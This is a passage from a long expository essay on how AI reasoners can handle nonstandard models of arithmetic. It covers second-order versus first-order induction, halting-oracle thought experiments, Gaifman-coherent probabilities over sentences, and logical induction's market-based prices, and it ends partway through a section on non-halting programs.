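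The sceptic's next reply is that the universe will run out of usable energy, so perhaps there is only a bounded amount of time, and first-order logic can describe that. If the agent knows the bound, this is correct, because every question about what happens before it is a dated one. The defender answers that nobody knows the bound for certain, and that it would be a mistake to build an AI that simply assumed its lifespan was finite. Besides, creatures in a truly infinite world, such as the unlimited grid of Conway's Game of Life, would presumably have the same debate. By the compactness theorem, an agent that was unsure of the bound could not express in first-order logic that time is finite, but its dated predictions would be the same either way. (Hartry Field's argument that physical time helps to fix what "finite" means concerns reference, not prediction.)

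### One axiom or infinitely many

The defender's other main argument is that second-order logic gives a simpler explanation. PA has a separate induction axiom for every formula. It would be a remarkable coincidence if physical time obeyed infinitely many independent rules, so they probably all hold for one reason, which the single second-order axiom states. An agent that thought in first-order logic would have to learn each induction axiom from separate evidence.

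An agent that gave each axiom in the schema a probability of 0.9, independently of the rest, would give the first hundred together a probability of about 0.00003, and the whole schema a probability of 0. The sceptic suggests changing how the agent learns so that it can give a positive probability to an infinite list of axioms. This is easy in principle, because a short program can print all of PA's axioms, and an agent that judges theories by the length of such programs will find PA simple.

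The agent can also have a single induction axiom in first-order logic. ACA₀ is a first-order theory with variables for numbers and for sets of numbers. Its induction axiom is one sentence about all sets, worded the same as the second-order axiom. Its comprehension axioms guarantee that, for each formula that does not quantify over sets, the numbers satisfying it form a set. There are infinitely many of these axioms, but a finite number of them imply the rest, because formulas are built from simple ones by a few operations and one axiom can cover each operation.

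ACA₀ proves exactly the same sentences of arithmetic as PA. It clearly proves all of PA's theorems, since its comprehension axioms turn each formula of arithmetic into a set to which induction applies. To see that it proves no others:

1. Take any arithmetical sentence that PA does not prove. By the completeness theorem, it is false in some model of PA.

2. Let the sets be those that formulas of arithmetic define in this model, where the formulas may refer to particular numbers in it.

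3. The comprehension axioms of ACA₀ are then true. So is its induction axiom, because PA's schema already covers each of these sets.

4. The numbers have not changed, so the sentence is still false. It is therefore false in a model of ACA₀, and ACA₀ does not prove it.

So a model in which the PA searcher halts becomes a model of ACA₀ in which it still halts. An agent that replaced the infinite schema with this single axiom would have a more compact hypothesis about time but still couldn't prove that the searcher runs forever. It would gain some speed, because certain theorems of PA have much shorter proofs in ACA₀. More generally, Stephen Kleene, William Craig and Robert Vaught showed that if a machine can list a theory's axioms and the theory has only infinite models, then the theory follows from finitely many first-order axioms in a larger vocabulary, and these axioms prove no new theorems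 in the original vocabulary.

If the defender answers that the second-order axiom under full semantics is a different and better hypothesis than the induction axiom of ACA₀, a measure of simplicity that counts symbols can't support that preference, because the two axioms are the same string of symbols. The theories do differ over new predicates, such as "the lamp is on at time t". The usual second-order rules let the agent apply induction to them at once, while ACA₀ needs a further comprehension axiom first. The programmer can tell the agent to add one whenever its vocabulary grows, as with PA's schema.

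### Set theory from the inside

Near the end of the dialogue, the sceptic asks how second-order logic would make an AI behave differently. The defender suggests that the AI should act as if only the smallest possible collection of numbers ever appears in physics, where "smallest" is relative to a true mathematical universe that the AI can never fully describe. The AI would then expect never to see a contradiction in set theory, although some models of set theory contain times when one appears. The defender is still working out how to formalise this reasoning.

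The sceptic guesses that the formal version would look just like a belief in first-order set theory, and calls second-order logic "how first-order set theory feels from the inside". This remark reflects a theorem of ZFC, which states that the natural numbers form the initial part of every model of PA that is a set. The theorem holds in all models of ZFC, even those whose "natural numbers" include nonstandard ones. An agent that reasons in ZFC can therefore prove what the defender says, that its own numbers are the smallest and that every other model has either the same numbers or extra ones, whether or not its own numbers are the standard ones.

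So the defender has not described any behaviour that first-order set theory, together with the rule of accepting Con(T), fails to produce. But the defender's last point still stands. Every time in physics might be finite even if no mind can fully express what that means.

Commenters also give a practical reason not to look for a difference in behaviour. Each logic can encode the other's proofs, so a program that appears to use second-order logic may actually run on first-order logic, or the reverse. One reader considers it hair-splitting to ask which logic the machine is really using.

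### A device that answers every halting question

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed a case in which an agent's language seems to restrict what it can learn. The agent finds a device that takes a description of any program and prints "halts" or "never halts". The device passes every test, and the agent should be able to consider the hypothesis that it is always right.

Some agents cannot consider the hypothesis that a device answers all halting questions correctly. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the observations so far and gives shorter ones more weight. It does not consider this hypothesis, because no program answers all halting questions correctly. An agent that uses PA can express the hypothesis in one first-order sentence. It can add a symbol D for the device's answers and write that, for every program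 p, D(p) is "halts" if and only if there is a step t at which p has halted.

The hypothesis is hard to test. If the device prints "never halts" for a program that does halt, the agent can discover the error by waiting for the program to halt, but waiting will never reveal that a printed "halts" is wrong. The sentence about D also has nonstandard interpretations in which the device correctly prints "halts" for the PA searcher because the searcher halts at a nonstandard step.

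The device lets the agent ask whether the PA searcher ever halts and read the answer this afternoon, instead of waiting indefinitely. An agent that believes only PA and the hypothesis cannot predict the answer, but one that believes ZFC and the hypothesis can predict "never halts". If the device prints "halts", the ZFC agent will conclude that the device is faulty, while the PA agent will conclude that PA is inconsistent and wait for a contradiction that never comes. The difference in axioms therefore changes a prediction about something the agent will soon see. Full semantics makes no further difference, since both agents work from what they can prove.

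Suppose next that the device answers every question in the language of arithmetic. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of that language defines which of its sentences are true, so the agent cannot define a correct answer. It can still describe one by adding a new symbol D, with axioms such as "the device prints 'true' for 'not φ' if and only if it prints 'false' for φ", and "it prints 'true' for '∀x φ(x)' if and only if it prints 'true' for φ(0), φ(1) and so on". If the agent also allows induction on formulas containing D, it can prove that the device prints "true" for each axiom of PA and then, step by step, for each line of any proof from those axioms. Since the device prints "false" for 0 = 1, PA is consistent. Assuming the device is reliable, an agent that could not settle whether the PA searcher halts can now prove that it never does.

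Dai's hardest version is a device that tells whether any sentence of second-order logic is valid. Yudkowsky at first doubted that an agent could state this hypothesis, then suggested stating it relative to a second-order set theory. Yudkowsky's device would print "true" for a sentence if every *set* that can serve as an interpretation makes the sentence true. Dai replied with a counterexample, the sentence "ST is false", where ST is the axioms of that set theory joined into one sentence. The universe of all sets makes ST true, so "ST is false" is not valid, and Dai's device prints "false". But the universe is too large to be a set. If no set is a model of ST, every set makes "ST is false" true, and Yudkowsky's device prints "true".

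Yudkowsky pointed out that in larger universes some set is a model of ST, so the two devices agree about this sentence there. The meaning of Yudkowsky's version therefore depends on how large the universe of sets is, and Dai still wanted to be able to consider the original device. Neither first-order nor second-order set theory gives the agent a formula that is certain to mean "valid in every interpretation, whatever its size".

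The agent could still use the device. It can predict "true" for every sentence it can derive by the second-order rules, and it can check that the answers never contradict one another. It could also ask the device about the two sentences that express the continuum hypothesis and its negation. ZFC implies no answer to either, so if the agent had come to trust the device, it could learn something from the printed answer that it could not prove from its axioms.

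## Probabilities over sentences and the weight they give to nonstandard models

An agent that acts only on what it can prove has no view on whether a machine halts if the agent's axioms don't settle the question. To price a ticket that pays out if the machine halts, the agent needs a probability. Suppose an agent that accepts PA gives probability 0.1 to "the PA searcher halts". If PA is consistent, the agent has in effect given weight 0.1 to models where the searcher halts at a nonstandard step, and no theorem of PA shows that this is a mistake.

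### Coherent probabilities

Let P give each sentence in the language of PA a number from 0 to 1. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call P coherent over PA if it meets two conditions:

1. If PA proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
2. If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

It follows that P(¬φ) = 1 − P(φ), since PA proves "φ or ¬φ", and that P(φ) ≤ P(ψ) whenever PA proves φ → ψ.

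Coherence is a demanding standard. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the 10^100th digit of π. Nobody has computed it, and a sensible person gives each possible digit a probability of about 1/10. But PA proves which digit it is, so a coherent assignment gives that digit probability 1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore describe coherence as the state a reasoner might reach after thinking for ever. The idealisation is useful here because PA's theorems are true in all models of PA. An agent that already knows all these theorems can be uncertain only about the sentences that PA leaves undecided, which are the ones on which nonstandard models can differ from the standard one.

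### A measure over completions

A coherent assignment over PA amounts to a probability distribution over the completions of PA. Garrabrant and colleagues credit this result to Haim Gaifman, who published it in 1964.

The easy direction goes from weights on completions to probabilities, with P(φ) defined as the total weight of the completions that contain φ. Every completion contains all of PA's theorems, so they get probability 1. No completion contains two incompatible sentences, so the probability of their disjunction is the sum of their probabilities.

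The other direction uses a list of all the sentences, φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and a tree that forks at each one. The root has weight 1, the branch for φ₁ has weight P(φ₁), and the branch for ¬φ₁ has the rest. The φ₁ branch then forks into "φ₁ and φ₂" and "φ₁ and ¬φ₂", each weighted by its probability, and so on. Coherence ensures that the weights of the two branches at each fork add up to the weight of the branch they split from, and that any combination PA refutes has weight 0. An infinite path that avoids all the refuted combinations is a completion of PA. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) use a tree of this kind in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* to describe all the probabilities that their logic allows.

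Mathematicians usually require a measure to be countably additive, which means that weights add up correctly over an infinite sequence of separate pieces as well as over finitely many. Compactness guarantees this. Suppose the completions that contain φ divide without overlap into those that contain ψ₁, those that contain ψ₂, and so on. Then PA together with φ, ¬ψ₁, ¬ψ₂ and so on has no model. By compactness, some finite part of this list has no model either, so finitely many of the ψs already cover every completion that contains φ. No completion contains any of the remaining ψs, so their probability is 0. The infinite sum therefore has only finitely many nonzero terms, and condition 2 applies. A standard theorem then extends the weights from sets that a single sentence describes to sets that take infinitely many sentences to describe.

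Yuan interprets a probability assignment over sentences as uncertainty about which model of PA is the "true" natural numbers. Under this interpretation, an agent that accepts Con(PA) rules out every model in which PA is inconsistent and scales up the weight of the rest.

The weights attach to completions, however, and models in which the same sentences are true share a completion. The ordinary numbers have the same completion as the nonstandard models of true arithmetic, so no probability over sentences can favour the ordinary numbers over those models. "Weight on nonstandard models" can only mean weight on false completions, which are completions that contain some sentence false of the ordinary numbers. Any error the agent makes is therefore an error about some sentence. All the models of a false completion are nonstandard.

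### Watching a machine that does not halt

The agent that gives "the PA searcher halts" probability 0.1 will keep that probability however long it watches the searcher run. PA settles every dated prediction about the searcher, so the agent already gave each observation probability 1, and learning something that had probability 1 changes no other probability.

Observation does change the probabilities if the agent doesn't know the machine's program. Add to PA a new symbol H, where H(t) means "the sealed machine has halted by step t", with axioms saying that it has not halted at step 0 and that once halted it stays halted. Let the induction schema cover formulas that contain H. These axioms don't settle whether the machine halts at any later step, so the agent is free to choose:

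- 0.9 for "the machine never halts", and so 0.1 for "the machine halts".
- 0.03 for halting at step 1, 0.015 for halting at step 2, and half as much again at each later step.

The probabilities for the separate steps add up to 0.06, which leaves 0.04 unaccounted for, but the assignment is still coherent. By compactness, the axioms together with "the machine halts", ¬H(1), ¬H(2) and so on have a model, so they have a completion, and the missing 0.04 can be assigned to it. An agent can hold these probabilities without intending this result or knowing about nonstandard numbers.

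After the agent has watched n steps without a halt, its probability that the machine halts is

(0.04 + 0.06/2ⁿ) / (0.94 + 0.06/2ⁿ).

This is 0.1 at the start, about 0.072 after one step and about 0.044 after five. It then falls towards a limit of 0.04/0.94, or about 0.043. After a billion steps, the agent would still pay 4% of the prize for a ticket, although it would assign almost no probability to a halt within the next billion steps.

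Countable additivity does not remove the remainder. The completions in which the machine halts divide into those in which it halts at step 1, those in which it halts at step 2, and so on, and those in which it halts at no ordinary step. Countable additivity requires the weights of all these pieces, including the last, to add up to 0.1, and they do.

### The Gaifman condition

Gaifman's 1964 paper also contains a rule that removes the remainder. It requires, for every formula F, that

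P(∃x F(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n)).

Equivalently, the probability that every number has F is the limit of the probabilities that the first n numbers all have it. Under this rule the agent must either lower its probability that the sealed machine halts to 0.06 or raise its probabilities of the machine halting at each step until they add up to 0.1. In both cases the agent's probability of a halt then falls towards 0 as it watches the machine keep running.

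For each formula F, the rule gives weight 0 to the ω-inconsistent completions that contain "some number has F" but refute every ordinary instance. There are only countably many formulas, so by countable additivity the set of all ω-inconsistent completions also has weight 0.

Hutter and colleagues show exactly what the condition contributes to learning. Suppose the agent has found that 0, 1, …, n all have F. Since "every number has F" implies this evidence, its new probability is

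P(∀x F(x)) / P(F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n)).

The ratio tends to 1 if and only if its denominator tends to P(∀x F(x)) and P(∀x F(x)) is positive. The first requirement is the Gaifman condition for F. This condition fails for the sealed machine, so the ratio for "never halts" tends to 0.9/0.94 instead of 1.

An agent's beliefs can also fail to meet the requirement of a positive starting probability. Hutter and colleagues consider an agent that treats the colour of each raven as the toss of a fair coin. However many black ravens it sees, it gives probability 1/2 to the next one being black and remains certain that some raven is not black. To learn a general claim, an agent has to start by giving that claim a positive probability.

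### The collapse into truth

If the agent knows a machine's program, the Gaifman condition fixes the probability of every arithmetical claim about the machine, because any assignment that is coherent over PA and satisfies the condition gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. The proof is by induction on the number of quantifiers.

1. Begin with sentences whose quantifiers are all bounded, as in "for every x below 1,000". A computation settles each of these, and PA proves the result. So coherence gives the true ones probability 1 and the false ones probability 0.

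2. Now take a sentence ∃x F(x), and suppose P already agrees with the truth about F(0), F(1) and so on. If ∃x F(x) is true, then some F(k) is true and has probability 1. F(k) implies ∃x F(x), so that has probability 1 as well.

3. If ∃x F(x) is false, every F(k) has probability 0. So does "F(0) or … or F(n)", for every n. The limit is 0, and by the Gaifman condition P(∃x F(x)) = 0.

4. A sentence ∀x F(x) is equivalent to the negation of ∃x ¬F(x), so P agrees with the truth about it too.

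5. PA proves every sentence equivalent to one that consists of a string of quantifiers followed by a bounded part. Repeating steps 2 to 4 therefore reaches every sentence.

This is Theorem 3 of *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026). The printed proof starts the induction at Σ1 sentences because PA proves all the true ones, but the induction has to start lower, since a false Σ1 sentence such as ¬Con(PA) already needs step 3. The printed theorem also has a product where it should have the sum from condition 2 of coherence. Neither error affects the result.

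An agent that satisfied both requirements would know whether any given program halts and whether any given theory is consistent. No formula of arithmetic could define its probabilities. Such a formula would define an approximation to P(φ) for each n, with an error of at most 1/2ⁿ. The formula "for every n, the nth approximation is within 1/2ⁿ of 1" would then be satisfied by exactly the true sentences, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

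### Fixing the numbers in advance

The collapse affects only sentences of pure arithmetic. The sealed machine can keep its probability of 0.1, because the truths of arithmetic don't determine when it halts. Gaifman and Marc Snir built a theory on this difference in 1982. They add finitely many "empirical" symbols, such as H, to the language of arithmetic, and allow only interpretations whose domain is the ordinary numbers, with the usual addition and multiplication. The interpretations differ only in what the empirical symbols mean. Every truth of arithmetic therefore has probability 1, and the agent is uncertain only about the world.

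Gaifman and Snir knew that no arithmetical formula defines such an assignment. They pointed out that its values on simple empirical sentences, those that combine claims like H(7) using only "not", "and" and "or", determine all its other values. They therefore counted an assignment as definable if a formula defines those simple values. Mercier and colleagues object that this removes the reason for including arithmetic, since the simple sentences contain nothing arithmetical except names of numbers. The objection seems right for an agent that has to use its probabilities. The simple values determine the probability that the PA searcher halts only in the sense that the truth determines it, and the agent has no way to work out that probability from them. Mercier and colleagues also consider a compromise that covers arithmetical sentences up to some fixed level of complexity. Formulas can define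 such assignments, but a program can compute them only if the arithmetical part is limited to bounded quantifiers.

Mercier and colleagues then argue that fixing the domain already implies the Gaifman condition. If the domain contains only 0, 1, 2 and so on, then "some number has F" is true in exactly those interpretations where at least one of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on is true. By countable additivity, its probability is the limit that the Gaifman condition requires.

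This argument assumes that the probability is a countably additive measure over the permitted interpretations. Compactness guaranteed this for completions of PA, but it doesn't once the domain is fixed, as Hutter and colleagues point out for a similar class of interpretations. Suppose an agent is certain that the sealed machine halts at an ordinary step, but considers every such step equally likely. To construct its probabilities, let Mₙ be the interpretation in which the machine halts at exactly step n. Because there are only countably many sentences, we can choose an infinite subsequence of the Mₙ along which each sentence's truth value eventually stops changing. Let P(φ) be 1 if φ ends up true and 0 if it ends up false. Then P gives probability 1 to every sentence true in all the permitted interpretations, and it is additive over incompatible sentences. But it gives probability 1 to "the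 machine halts" and probability 0 to "the machine has halted by step n" for every n.

So fixing the domain yields the Gaifman condition only when combined with countable additivity. Mercier and colleagues' conclusion still holds without the condition, because fixing the ordinary numbers as the domain is enough to give every arithmetical truth probability 1, and Tarski's theorem then applies.

The lottery also shows that an agent can know all of arithmetic and still have beliefs about the world that involve nonstandard numbers. Its P gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1. But if we read P as a weight on completions in the language with H, all the weight is on one in which the machine halts at a nonstandard step.

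### Probabilities that a program can approach

Hilary Putnam wanted a formal theory of learning from evidence to have a language rich enough for science and probabilities accessible enough for the theory to serve as the design for a learning machine. Mercier and colleagues take this to mean that the language must include at least arithmetic and that, ideally, a program can compute the probabilities. They drop the Gaifman condition because it makes the probabilities undefinable. They also drop the fixed domain, keeping only coherence.

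Some coherent assignments are limit-computable, or Δ2, which means that a program can produce an endless series of guesses for each sentence that converges to its probability. The simplest example comes from a single completion of PA, with probability 1 for the sentences in it and 0 for the others. Building a completion sentence by sentence requires testing whether each sentence is consistent with PA and the earlier choices, and no program can carry out all these tests. But a program can guess that each sentence is consistent until it finds a refutation, and then revise that choice and the later ones that depended on it. Each choice changes only finitely often, so the guesses converge.

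An agent whose only probabilities are 0 and 1 can't learn anything, since evidence never changes either one. Mercier and colleagues therefore mix several completions. One completion might start from "the sealed machine has halted by step 3" and another from its negation, each with weight 1/2. The mixture is still limit-computable, and so are its probabilities conditional on any evidence that has positive probability under it.

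They don't regard this as accessible enough. The agent never knows how close its current guess is to the final value, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results that hold only in the limit, but they can often say how fast an estimate improves with more data, and nothing similar is available here.

However, no coherent assignment over PA is computable. Suppose a program could compute P to any desired accuracy. It could then follow the tree of sentences from the root, taking a branch with weight above 0 at each fork. At least one such branch always exists, and the program can find it by computing both weights more and more accurately. PA refutes no combination of sentences along this path, because refuted combinations have weight 0. The path is therefore a computable completion of PA, which contradicts Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The same argument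 rules out a program that only produces ever better lower bounds for each probability, because a lower bound for P(¬φ) gives an upper bound for P(φ). Real programs must therefore violate coherence at every finite stage. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) does so too, and its probabilities become coherent only in the limit.

The same tree shows that if some formula of arithmetic defines an agent's coherent P, as is the case for every limit-computable P, then P gives all its weight to false completions. Suppose P gave true arithmetic weight a > 0. Along the path of true sentences the weight falls towards a, so after some point it stays below 1.5a. At every later fork the true branch has weight at least a, which leaves less than 0.5a for the false one. The values of P would then identify the true branch, so a formula defining P would yield a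 definition of truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. P therefore gives true arithmetic weight 0. It can still give many individual truths a high probability, including Con(PA), because the completions that carry the weight may go wrong only about sentences far down the list.

### When nonstandard numbers have names

The Gaifman condition refers to the instances F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, and it excludes nonstandard numbers only if this list contains no other instances. Hutter and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they extended the theory to higher-order logic. They used Church's simple type theory with Henkin semantics, which is compact, so a probability over its sentences again corresponds to a countably additive measure.

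Most types in this logic, such as functions of functions, have no standard list of names like 0, S0, SS0. Hutter and colleagues therefore let the instances in the Gaifman condition run over all closed terms, which are expressions that name something and contain no free variables. They call an interpretation "separating" if any two different functions that have names give different values for some argument that also has a name. A probability satisfies their version of the condition if and only if it gives weight 0 to the interpretations that aren't separating.

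Hutter and colleagues also prove that suitable starting probabilities exist for any countable vocabulary. They list the sentences that are true in some separating interpretation, choose one such interpretation for each, and give the ith a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), so that the weights add up to 1. The resulting probabilities satisfy the Gaifman condition and are positive for every listed sentence, so an agent that starts with them can learn any general claim that is true in some separating interpretation. Hutter and colleagues admit that such an agent is "fictitious", because it would have to carry out many steps that no program can. The axioms of arithmetic, for example, form a single sentence in this logic, which has a positive starting probability. If the only names for numbers are built from 0, successor, addition and multiplication, an agent that came to accept this sentence would know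 every truth of arithmetic, which is far beyond what any program can do.

Suppose next that the language has a predicate B, and take an interpretation with nonstandard numbers in which B is true of everything except one nonstandard number c. "Some number lacks B" is true in this interpretation, but every named number has B. The interpretation is therefore not separating, so the condition gives it no weight.

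Many versions of higher-order logic also have a description operator, which turns a predicate that is true of exactly one thing into a name for that thing. "The number that lacks B" is then a closed term, and in this interpretation it names c. Applying S to it gives names for c + 1, c + 2 and so on, and further descriptions name c − 1 and the numbers before it. Because these terms are now in the list of instances, the interpretation passes the test, and an agent that gives it weight can keep believing in an exception to B however many ordinary cases it checks. Hutter and colleagues found no axioms for the operator that would prevent this, so they left it out of their logic. Omitting it loses little, because sentences that contain descriptions can be rewritten without them.

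A designer could also restrict the instances for numbers to 0, S0, SS0 and so on, even if the language contains other names. But the designer would then be relying on a definite idea of that series, as does anyone who uses the strong form of the ω-rule.

### Giving existence claims weight only through their instances

The Gaifman condition covers formulas of every complexity, but predictions about machines mostly involve Σ1 and Π1 sentences. This raises the question of whether an agent could adopt the condition for those sentences alone.

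Abram Demski suggested something of this kind in 2013, when Yudkowsky asked why physical time should not be a random model of PA. Demski had earlier proposed a prior that builds a theory at random. In the variant that Garrabrant and colleagues describe, the process draws programs at random forever, with shorter ones more likely, and reads each program's output as sentences. It adds these to the theory if they are consistent with what it has already accepted. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the resulting completion. "The PA searcher halts" is fairly short and consistent with PA, so it has some chance of being among the first sentences drawn. It therefore gets a positive probability, although every one of its instances is false.

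Demski's remedy was to stop existence claims from getting probability just for being short. For example, the claim that Goldbach's conjecture is false says that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. It would get its weight only from claims such as "it fails at 1,000" and "it fails at 1,002", and would lose weight as the agent ruled out those cases. In the random process, a theory has to include a specific example before it can include the existence claim. The rule excludes no theory, because the process can write down an example that it has not yet refuted, but it changes how likely each theory is. Demski was not sure that the rule would behave correctly when one quantifier occurs inside another.

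If an agent is coherent over PA, the rule gives every false Σ1 sentence probability 0, because PA refutes each instance. So every true Π1 sentence has probability 1, and the agent is certain that the PA searcher never halts. This has a drawback for Π2 sentences, which have one more quantifier. They state that for every x there is a y that passes a computable test, as in "This program halts on every input". If an agent's probabilities for true Π1 sentences converge to 1, and it satisfies some plausible coherence conditions, then it gives some short, true Π2 sentences probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. Will Sawin and Demski proved this in July 2013 at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, and MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced the written version.

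Some true Π2 sentence must get a probability below 0.01, because no limit-computable method can tell which programs halt on every input. If a Π2 sentence is false, then for some number k the sentence "no y passes the test for k" is a true Π1 sentence. The agent gives that sentence probability 1, so it gives the false Π2 sentence probability 0. If every true Π2 sentence had probability at least 0.01, the agent's guesses would end up above 0.005 for the true ones and below 0.005 for the false ones, which would be a limit-computable way to tell them apart.

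If a program's guesses converge to a coherent probability assignment P over PA, then P cannot give probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence. If it did, following branches of positive probability through the tree would produce a limit-computable completion of PA that contained every true Π1 sentence. Rosser's argument for the first incompleteness theorem, applied to programs with a halting oracle, shows that no such completion exists. So P gives some machine that never halts a positive probability of halting, all of it at nonstandard steps.

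## How a computable reasoner can learn to expect ordinary numbers

No program can compute a coherent probability over PA, so a program that assigns probabilities to sentences has to start with incoherent ones and improve them as it runs. *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, describes one such method. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one answer to how an agent should assign something like probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor refuted. A reasoner that uses this method and accepts only PA never stops doubting that PA is consistent. But it comes to expect no proof of a contradiction within any length that a program can compute, so its dated predictions resemble those of an agent that believes in ordinary numbers only.

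### A market in sentences

The method treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.7. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every sentence. A separate process publishes theorems. For example, by day n it might have published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

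Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. A trader must compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, and the number of shares it buys or sells must vary continuously with the prices.

The published theorems leave many sentences unsettled, so the value of a trader's shares depends on which of those sentences are true. A world is *open* on a given day if it assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, in keeping with the usual meanings of "not", "and" and "or", and assigns "true" to every theorem published so far. A trader exploits the market if its losses stay within some fixed limit in every open world on every day, while its possible gains have no limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

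Suppose a share of "the PA searcher halts" costs 20 cents and a share of "the PA searcher never halts" costs 30 cents. A trader buys ten shares of each for $5. Once the process has published the theorem that exactly one of these sentences is true, the twenty shares are worth $10 in every open world, so the trader has gained $5 without knowing which sentence is true. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat the trade every day and exploit the market. The sum of the two prices must therefore approach $1.

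A trader can ignore almost every question and still improve the prices. Scientific laws can also be useful while leaving almost every question open, according to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *towards a formal scientific epistemology*. Conservation of energy, for instance, implies nothing about the half-life of tritium.

### How a program finds the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion. On day n, their algorithm does the following:

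1. It takes the first n traders from a list that includes every polynomial-time trader. Each entry on the list is a program with a polynomial time limit.

2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down each copy's trades so that it cannot lose more than its budget in any open world.

3. It combines the copies into one large trader, in which the copy of trader k with budget b has weight 1/2^(k+b). The weights keep the total possible loss finite. If any polynomial-time trader exploits the market, the combined trader does so too.

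4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars that day, whichever sentences are true.

Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because the combined trader's orders vary continuously with the prices. At these prices, the trader buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it cannot gain. The algorithm can find a close enough approximation by trying one list of fractions after another. The combined trader then gains less than $1 in total across all days, so it does not exploit the market, and neither does any polynomial-time trader.

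### Permanent doubt about open sentences

Under the criterion, the price of each sentence converges. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60, gaining 20 cents each time. The limiting prices are also coherent, because traders could exploit any lasting incoherence, as they could with the two sentences about the searcher.

The limiting price of a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes is never $0 or $1. For example, a trader that starts with $1 can buy one share of "PA is inconsistent" when the price falls below $1/2, another when it falls below $1/4, another below $1/8, and so on, always spending less than $1 in total. Because PA never refutes the sentence, on every day it is true in some open world, where each share is worth $1. If the price tended to $0, the trader would buy arbitrarily many shares and exploit the market. A similar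 trader that sells shares keeps the price from tending to $1.

The reasoner's probability for Con(PA) therefore converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that the limiting probability of any sentence PA does not refute is at least C/2^k, where k is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a positive constant. "PA is inconsistent" is fairly short, so its bound is higher than for most sentences.

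The limiting prices are coherent and limit-computable, and therefore definable. By Tarski's theorem, any definable coherent probability gives no weight to true arithmetic, so the limiting prices give all their weight to false completions of PA.

### Confidence up to any computable length

Let D(N) again mean that no proof of a contradiction in PA has N or fewer symbols, and let f be any function that a program can compute. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the reasoner's probability on day n for D(f(n)) tends to 1 as n grows. This holds even if f grows very fast, for example if f(n) is a tower of n 2s.

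The proof relies on two facts. First, if PA is consistent, it proves each of these sentences, because they are dated predictions. Second, a trader can write the sentences quickly, because it can refer to f(n) by giving the program for f instead of writing out the number.

A trader could buy one share in D(f(n)) when its price on day n is below 99 cents, wait until the published theorems settle the sentence, and then look for another underpriced sentence in the series. The wait may be extremely long, but the trader gains at least a cent on each share and never has more than $1 at risk. If the day-n price were below 99 cents on infinitely many days, this trader would exploit the market. The same argument works for any margin, and for any series of theorems that a fast program can write out.

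The reasoner can therefore assign high probabilities to sentences long before their proofs are published. If f(n) is 10ⁿ, the sentence for day 100 is D(10^100), whose shortest proof in PA has around 10^95 symbols by Pudlák's bound. A process that publishes proofs in order of length would not reach it until about day 10^95. But the result concerns the whole series and doesn't guarantee that the reasoner assigns D(10^100) a high probability on day 100.

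### Why the doubt and the confidence are compatible

Suppose the price of "PA is inconsistent" settles at 10 cents. For each ordinary number N, PA proves D(N), so the price of D(N) tends to $1. The 10% probability that PA is inconsistent therefore lies entirely on completions that contain "PA is inconsistent" and all of D(0), D(1), D(2) and so on. In the models of these completions, the "proof" of a contradiction has a nonstandard number of symbols.

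For any ordinary n, f(n) is also ordinary, however large, so D(f(n)) is true in those models too. The day-n price of "there is a contradiction within f(n) symbols" can therefore fall to 0 while the price of "there is a contradiction, but only beyond f(n) symbols" tends to 10 cents. These limiting prices violate the Gaifman condition.

A trader that sells shares in "PA is inconsistent" at 10 cents every day does not exploit the market, even though nobody will ever find a contradiction. The seller owes $1 per share in the open worlds where the sentence is true, and PA never rules all of these out, so its possible losses grow without limit. As Garrabrant and colleagues put it, the published theorems never provide evidence against nonstandard numbers, so the reasoner remains open to them.

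A stricter criterion could value shares only by what is true of the ordinary numbers. The seller would then exploit the market, and meeting this criterion would require the price of every true sentence of arithmetic to tend to $1. By Tarski's theorem, no program can compute such prices. A computable reasoner can meet the original criterion only because that criterion includes the worlds with nonstandard contradictions.

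### Whether this is trust in consistency

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their result about D(f(n)) is unimpressive by itself. A program could get the same result by assuming that every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction, but it would trust an inconsistent theory for as long as the contradiction took to find. A logical inductor (a reasoner that meets the criterion) does better. If a fast program writes out a series of inconsistent theories, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being inconsistent tends to 1, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long for anyone to have found by then.

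They then raise the objection that the result concerns computations that search for contradictions, not the consistency of PA itself, and accept this as "precisely correct". They write that the reasoner, if asked about PA's consistency in general, will "start waxing philosophical about non-standard numbers".

The concession affects an agent's reasoning more than its predictions. Any proof an agent encounters has an ordinary length, so confidence in the bounded claims covers every contradiction that could affect it. But the agent can't treat Con(PA) as settled when it draws further conclusions. Many other claims that a particular program never halts follow from Con(PA) but not from PA alone, and doubt about Con(PA) can carry over to them.

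### Programs that do not halt

The results about consistency are special cases of results about halting. Suppose a fast program writes out a series of machines, one for each day. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish three cases:

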